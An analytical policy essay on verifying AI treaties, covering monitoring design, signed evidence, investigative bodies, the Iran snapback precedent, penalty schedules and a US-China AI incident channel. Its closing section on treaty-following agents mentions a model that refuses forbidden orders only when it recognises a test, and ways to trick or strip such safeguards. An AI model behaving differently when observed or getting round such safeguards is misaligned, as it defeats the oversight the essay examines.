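Daley wants monitoring systems to ease the trade-off between transparency and security through a property he calls filterability. The system should separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it. The inspected side should be able to confirm what the system collected, kept and passed on, rather than having to rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they should not have seen.

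Some of the proposed devices already do part of this. Hashes conceal the contents of the laboratory's traffic, though the number sent each hour might still show how busy the data centre was unless the device sent them at a constant rate. Raw sensor readings are riskier. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out an AI model's design from the magnetic field around a chip. Inspectors could keep such readings in a sealed facility and report only whether they matched the declaration.

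Inspectors could learn a lot even from simple answers, since twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one possibility among about a million. The parties would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as how much each answer revealed. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI might eventually ask the questions, because operators could erase its memory afterwards. Both sides would first have to trust that AI, which might be harder than trusting a human inspector.

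Better AI analysis lets rivals learn even more from the summary reports on chip use that worried Daley. An AI system might combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out how quickly a country could switch its chips to military work. A rival could also store today's reports and analyse them years later with better software.

Daley thinks this could become self-defeating. A government that fears what its data might reveal will provide less of it, so its rival becomes less certain that it is complying. The rival then asks for more access, which makes the government more worried about spying. Better analysis can leave both sides worse off, because monitors can infer more from any data they receive.

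The argument is plausible, but the problem is much worse for some checks than for others. Limits on the connections between chips reveal little about the work the chips are doing, and a location check can be designed to reveal only which region a chip is in. A scheme that relied mostly on such checks would give rivals less to analyse. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced the information that leaks from six narrow verification tasks. It is still unknown whether anyone could do this for a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

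### How long it would take to build

Baker and colleagues expect less from inspections than Scher and Thiergart do. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by allowing inspectors more access. Baker and colleagues treat searches for hidden clusters as a supplement to other checks, because inspectors have to know where to look. Both reports recommend tracking chips from the factory, which would give inspectors a definite place to start. The choice between access and technology depends partly on politics, because a government that would never admit foreign inspectors to its best laboratory will have to wait for the verification technology to be developed.

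That wait could be long. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and add it to existing chips, but most of the other mechanisms they examined need years of research. Baker and colleagues warn that precise monitoring might then require making and installing millions of sensors or taps, one for every chip. They recommend starting with pilot projects, then having leading security experts try to break the devices before mass production begins.

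Spending on verification research has been small relative to the problem. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware-based mechanisms, not all of it for verification. A government that wanted an agreement soon would have to begin with inventories, inspections, cameras and interviews, and accept more uncertainty while engineers developed the remaining methods.

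Delay also makes the task harder because algorithms keep improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, the declared run would need only about 120 chips in five years. In a 40,000-chip data centre, the best power monitoring could not account for 5.9% of capacity, which would then be enough for nearly fifty such runs every 100 days. Baker and colleagues accept that no system can indefinitely prevent a given AI capability from spreading. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do.

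## Making findings believable and responses predictable

A government that catches a laboratory training a secret AI model still has to convince others that its evidence is genuine, and they have to agree on a response before training ends. In the model described earlier, better monitoring raises the chance of detection, *p*, but the chance that governments act, *q*, depends more on whether they trust the evidence and what they have already promised to do about a violation.

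### Signed data and sealed equipment

In the 1970s and 1980s, US engineers at Sandia National Laboratories worked on seismic stations that would be placed in the Soviet Union to detect nuclear tests. The Americans needed to know that nobody had altered the readings. The Soviets would not accept encrypted messages, because they had to be able to check that the stations were sending nothing else. Digital signatures largely met both demands. A station would send each reading in plain text with a signature, so the Soviets could read everything, but any change they made would invalidate the signature. Stations in the test-ban treaty's monitoring network now sign their data.

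A valid signature doesn't show that the device was measuring the right thing. A violator could point a camera that signs its images at a screen, or clip a current sensor to the wrong cable. Inspectors therefore have to install the sensors themselves and seal them in place. The IAEA has long used one kind of seal with a unique pattern of scratches inside. Inspectors photograph the pattern before the seal is used and check it against the photograph when they remove the seal.

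Evidence also needs a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) divides its samples between at least two laboratories and adds decoy samples to catch any laboratory that reports nerve agent where there is none.

These precautions can restore much of the confidence that forgeries take away. In the earlier example, a government that thought misleading pictures had become common was only 40% sure of a breach after seeing a satellite picture of a banned missile. If signatures and seals cut the chance of a misleading picture from 10% to 2%, the same picture would make the government 77% sure, just above the 75% it needed to vote for sanctions.

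Kerr thinks signed records could reduce the need for intrusive inspections of sensitive materials. She recommends that negotiators agree early on shared inventories and on how to measure compliance. Early agreement would help because a violator can dispute a method more convincingly after that method has produced an unwelcome result.

### How provenance records have performed

News organisations and camera makers already sign photographs. Under the main standard, Content Credentials, a camera signs each picture at capture, and editing software adds a signed entry for each change. Together these entries form a provenance record, a tamper-evident history of the file.

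The standard has had a mixed start. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to see this. In September, Nikon had suspended its authentication service after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued, so honest photographers lost their guarantee too. Hidden watermarks, a related method, did somewhat better in 2026, when one helped expose the fake picture of a destroyed American radar, though only after the picture had spread.

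Treaty inspectors could avoid the problem that the Washington Post found, because they would receive files directly from their sensors. Nikon's problem is more worrying, because if someone found a similar flaw in a treaty's cameras, inspectors would have to replace the keys and decide whether to trust anything the cameras had signed earlier. A violator might publicise such a flaw to discredit old evidence of its violations.

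Provenance records are also less useful for pictures that come from elsewhere. Most genuine pictures have no such record, so a missing one is not evidence of forgery. Satellite companies could digitally sign every image they sell, which would let anyone check whether a newspaper or government had altered it. Governments would still have to trust the company. Planet Labs withheld images of the war with Iran at Washington's request, which would not reassure a rival of the United States.

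### Two sources and a shared tool

A government can also recover confidence by finding a second source. In the earlier example, a shipping record as reliable as the doubtful picture would raise the government's confidence from 40% to 80%. But this works only if the errors in the two sources are independent.

Suppose analysts use the same AI tool to interpret the picture and the shipping record. Each source still points to a breach 60% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. Some of the misleading results now come from a fault in the tool, which affects both sources at once.

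| Share of each source's misleading results that comes from the tool | Chance that both sources mislead when there is no breach | Government's confidence after seeing both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 80% |
| One tenth | 1.8% | 69% |
| Half | 5.3% | 43% |

Even a small shared fault takes the government below the 75% it requires. If the tool causes half of the misleading results, the second source adds almost nothing. A violator who learned to deceive the tool would have the same effect, and would need to learn how only once.

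Two governments could strengthen a finding by analysing the raw data separately, with different software. The programs need to have learned from different satellite pictures, since otherwise they may make the same mistakes. At least one team should also have people who can reach a conclusion without the software.

### Who should judge the evidence

Under the compute agreement that Daley describes in War on the Rocks, the joint secretariat would answer to both governments. Brazil and Argentina have run a joint nuclear inspectorate since 1991, with each country's inspectors visiting the other's plants. Both countries have reason to trust it because each takes part in every finding, but they set it up after their rivalry had faded. If the United States and China governed a secretariat equally, either could block a finding against itself. That risk would be smaller if the secretariat could publish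 measurements, such as the number of chips that failed to respond, without a vote and leave the two governments to argue about what the results meant.

Several countries can analyse evidence together without involving the accused country. After an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan in March 2010 and killed 46 sailors, South Korea invited experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden to join its investigation. The investigators blamed a North Korean torpedo. Sweden's participation was useful because it was not an American ally at the time and had an embassy in North Korea. But this did not convince China and Russia, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming the attacker. A multinational team is most likely to convince governments that are undecided and trust at least one of its members.

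A standing international body has the widest legitimacy, but it depends on the countries that control its mandate. In 2017, Russia used its veto to end the joint UN and OPCW investigation in Syria. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify who had used chemical weapons, and it formed an attribution team that no single country could veto. Russia and Syria said the OPCW had no right to assign blame and rejected the team's reports.

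Russia has acted against other investigators too. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in their car for hacking its wireless network. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, after the panel began investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up a new monitoring team. Russia can't veto this team's mandate, but it can dismiss the team as a group of rivals.

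Governments attack such bodies because a respected finding is hard for allies to ignore. Without one, an ally can say it is waiting for the facts. A new agreement should therefore give its investigators a mandate and budget that do not need regular renewal by consensus.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause a model's development if its risks were unacceptable. A response could then quickly follow the experts' judgement. But when they wrote, the institutes they listed were in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China would be unlikely to let a network without a Chinese member stop its training runs.

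The network would also need to agree on what counts as proof. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti, who suggests that testers work backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers to halt a project, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil, in another treaty proposal, would instead make developers prove that a model is safe. That would remove much of the accuser's burden, because doubtful evidence would count against the developer. It could also stop harmless projects, since Britain's AI institute says tests cannot yet certify that a system is safe.

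### The Iranian snapback

Governments can also decide on a response before they know who will break the rules. In Daley's hypothetical agreement, the parties define a significant breach and its consequences in advance. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran came close to this. It set deadlines for consultation and included a procedure for restoring UN sanctions that no country could veto.

If Iran and the inspectors disagreed about access to a suspect site, the agreement allowed a total of 24 days for them, and then a joint commission, to settle the dispute and for Iran to let the inspectors in. Other complaints could go through the commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board, a process that would take 35 days unless the parties agreed to extend it. A party that was still dissatisfied could notify the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council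 voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could veto almost any new sanctions on Iran, but under this procedure, known as snapback, a veto could only block continued relief.

Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019, the year after the United States left. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, but most Council members replied that it had given up that right by leaving. Britain, France and Germany still had the right but hoped to save the agreement. They did not trigger snapback until 28 August 2025, less than two months before the right expired. They offered to delay the sanctions by up to six months if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not satisfy them. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the sanctions relief. A week later, a Russian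 and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

Snapback therefore worked as intended, since Iran's friends could not block it. But somebody still had to start the procedure, and the three European governments put that off for six years. Russia and China then refused to recognise the result, partly because they thought the Europeans had skipped the agreement's dispute procedure. The UN could restore the legal duty to enforce sanctions, but it could not make Russia and China, two of the most important countries, enforce them.

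The sanctions did not restore compliance either. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June, and Iran had then restricted the IAEA's inspectors. After snapback, Iran declared void an arrangement for their return. The bombing and the American withdrawal probably mattered more than the sanctions, so the case is poor evidence of how snapback would affect a country that still benefited from an agreement. It does show the weakness of a penalty that can be used only once. The 2015 text recorded Iran's warning that it might stop complying if the sanctions returned, and by late 2025 the Europeans had little left to threaten Iran with or to offer it.

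### Automatic penalties and false alarms

An AI agreement would need a faster procedure. In the earlier example of a sixteen-week training run, monitors noticed something odd on day 42. If they had started the full Iran procedure that day, without waiting for confirmation, it would have ended on day 107, five days before the run did. If they had first taken eight weeks to confirm the breach, the penalty would have arrived more than seven weeks after the run ended.

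Faster penalties leave less time to discover a mistake. Suppose a country breaks an agreement in 5% of years, and monitors raise an alarm in 90% of the years with a breach and 5% of those without. Slightly more than half of the alarms would be false. A severe penalty after every alarm would punish an innocent country more often than not and, as Lippitz and Strait's calculation showed, weaken deterrence.

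Requiring a second, independent check with the same error rates to confirm each alarm would reduce the share of alarms that are false to about 6%, but the parties would catch 81% of breaches instead of 90%. If a response always followed a confirmed alarm, the penalty needed to deter a breach would rise only from 0.11*g* to 0.23*g*, where *g* is the violator's gain. If the parties instead responded to a single alarm only half the time, they would need a penalty of 1.22*g*. A predictable response lowers the required penalty enough that the parties can accept a small increase in it to avoid acting on false alarms.

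Snapback had no such check. A participant could start it by notifying the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance, whatever the evidence. An AI agreement could instead let the first alarm trigger measures that are easy to reverse, and reserve severe penalties for a confirmed breach or a refusal to cooperate. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Event | Deadline | Automatic result |
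|---|---|---|
| Monitors report an anomaly | 3 days to explain | The suspect chips stop work and the operator preserves their records |
| The explanation is missing or inadequate | 5 days to admit inspectors | Chip deliveries to the operator stop |
| The country refuses access, or two independent checks confirm the breach | 7 days to shut down the run | Wider trade penalties begin, and other parties may exceed their own limits by a fixed amount |
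| The run continues | None | The other parties may leave the agreement |

A country that refused to cooperate could face the severe penalties in eight days. An innocent country could avoid them by opening the building, though it would lose several days of computing. The other parties could agree to pay for the lost time, which would discourage them from raising alarms to slow down a rival. It is also harder to dispute whether a country refused access than what a sensor reading means. But a country may have an honest reason to refuse, such as a military project in the same data centre, so the parties would have to agree on managed access beforehand.

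None of this can force a powerful country to accept its punishment. Stopping chip deliveries would work only while the country got its chips from other parties. The schedule would mainly help governments that want to respond but fear going first, because each could say it was only keeping a promise.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Some alarms will come from accidents. On 21 September 2026, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that the United States was proposing a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two countries had agreed to create one by the end of Xi's visit to Washington four days later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) calls it "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two countries also established a separate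 AI Dialogue, in which officials discuss the technology's risks and benefits. Their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The channel was not yet working in mid-November. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, had discussed how it might operate, but VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The Shenzhen summit on 19 November brought another promise of cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Neither government has announced that the channel has opened.

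They also have not published a definition of an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and also asks who would sit at each end. OpenAI's unread email about the Medicare intrusion showed why the second question matters.

A government's warning about an incident can help distinguish an accident from a violation, because a government has little reason to reveal a secret operation that nobody has noticed. A 2024 Lawfare article gave the example of an American autonomous craft that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military might want to tell China's military at once that the craft's behaviour was unintended. The article also described a scenario in which an AI system in a third country starts gathering money and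 trying to get into critical infrastructure. The United States and China might have only minutes to work together.

Suppose AI agents from one country enter another's electricity network, and the victim thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If governments promptly report 80% of their accidents but only 20% of their attacks, a prompt report should raise the victim's estimate of the chance of an accident to 80%, and silence should lower it to 20%. But if attackers learn to report as often as governments that have had real accidents, a report no longer helps the victim distinguish an accident from an attack.

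A government could abuse the channel by preparing an apology before an attack. It could also send vague warnings to find out what its rival had already detected, or send so many trivial ones that the rival's officials stopped reading them. The parties could discourage false reports by requiring the sender to stop the system, identify what it had reached and preserve its logs for inspection. A report should also count for more if it arrives before the victim complains. But even an early report should only reduce the penalty for a breach, because if it removed the penalty, a country could escape punishment by reporting a deliberate breach as an accident.

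Even an honest government can't warn a rival about an accident its own companies haven't found, so the channel depends on domestic rules that make companies search their records and report quickly.

Existing channels between the United States and China have sometimes failed when relations were bad. China cancelled talks under their 1998 agreement on maritime safety in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, still take the maritime talks as a model. They argue that such contacts last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some practical benefit. A channel that technical staff used every month for minor incidents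 would probably be more dependable in a crisis than one reserved for disasters.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments could try to prevent some breaches by building compliance into their AI agents. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that obey their users except when an instruction would break a particular treaty. If a treaty forbade attacks on electricity networks and an officer told an agent to shut down a rival's substation, the agent would compare the order with the treaty and refuse. It would also have to reject any forbidden method it generated itself while pursuing a legal goal.

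The proposal extends methods that AI companies already use to train models to follow written principles. It starts with agents that governments deploy and with treaties written for the purpose. The agents would interpret a treaty under the ordinary rules of international law, or under special rules with a tribunal to settle disputes. States would be responsible for what the agents they deployed did, which would weaken the excuse that a machine acted alone. If the treaty required agents to be trained to follow it, deploying one without that training would itself be a breach.

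According to the paper, countries could perhaps make believable promises this way with less intrusive monitoring. That would be a large gain, because an agent that refuses to commit a breach leaves nothing to detect or punish. Such agents could also protect a government from accidents and from officials who acted without permission. A leader whose ministries ran mostly on these agents would need to involve more people in a secret violation, which would partly offset AI's reduction in the number of potential informers.

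Before relying on the promise, a rival would need evidence that the agent refused forbidden orders in real use as well as in tests, because a model that recognised tests could refuse only during them. The rival would also have to confirm that the government was using the same model it had shown to inspectors and had not retrained it afterwards. A hash of the model would help confirm this only if it came from the machines running the agent.

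The agent could also follow the treaty faithfully and still help break it. An officer might divide the attack on the substation among ten agents, each with a harmless-looking task, or tell them that the substation was a simulation. An enemy could also exploit the safeguard by planting false records that made a legitimate military target look protected. Governments might hesitate to give their armed forces agents that a rival could trick into stopping.

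The most serious objection to treaty-following agents is that a government could also keep agents without the restriction. The existence of a thousand treaty-following agents wouldn't rule out one that lacks it, so verifying conduct would require finding hidden models. That may be harder than finding a hidden training run, because a government could train a model openly, remove the safeguard from a copy and run the copy in a single room. A model with 400 billion parameters would fit in the memory of two servers with eight H100s each.
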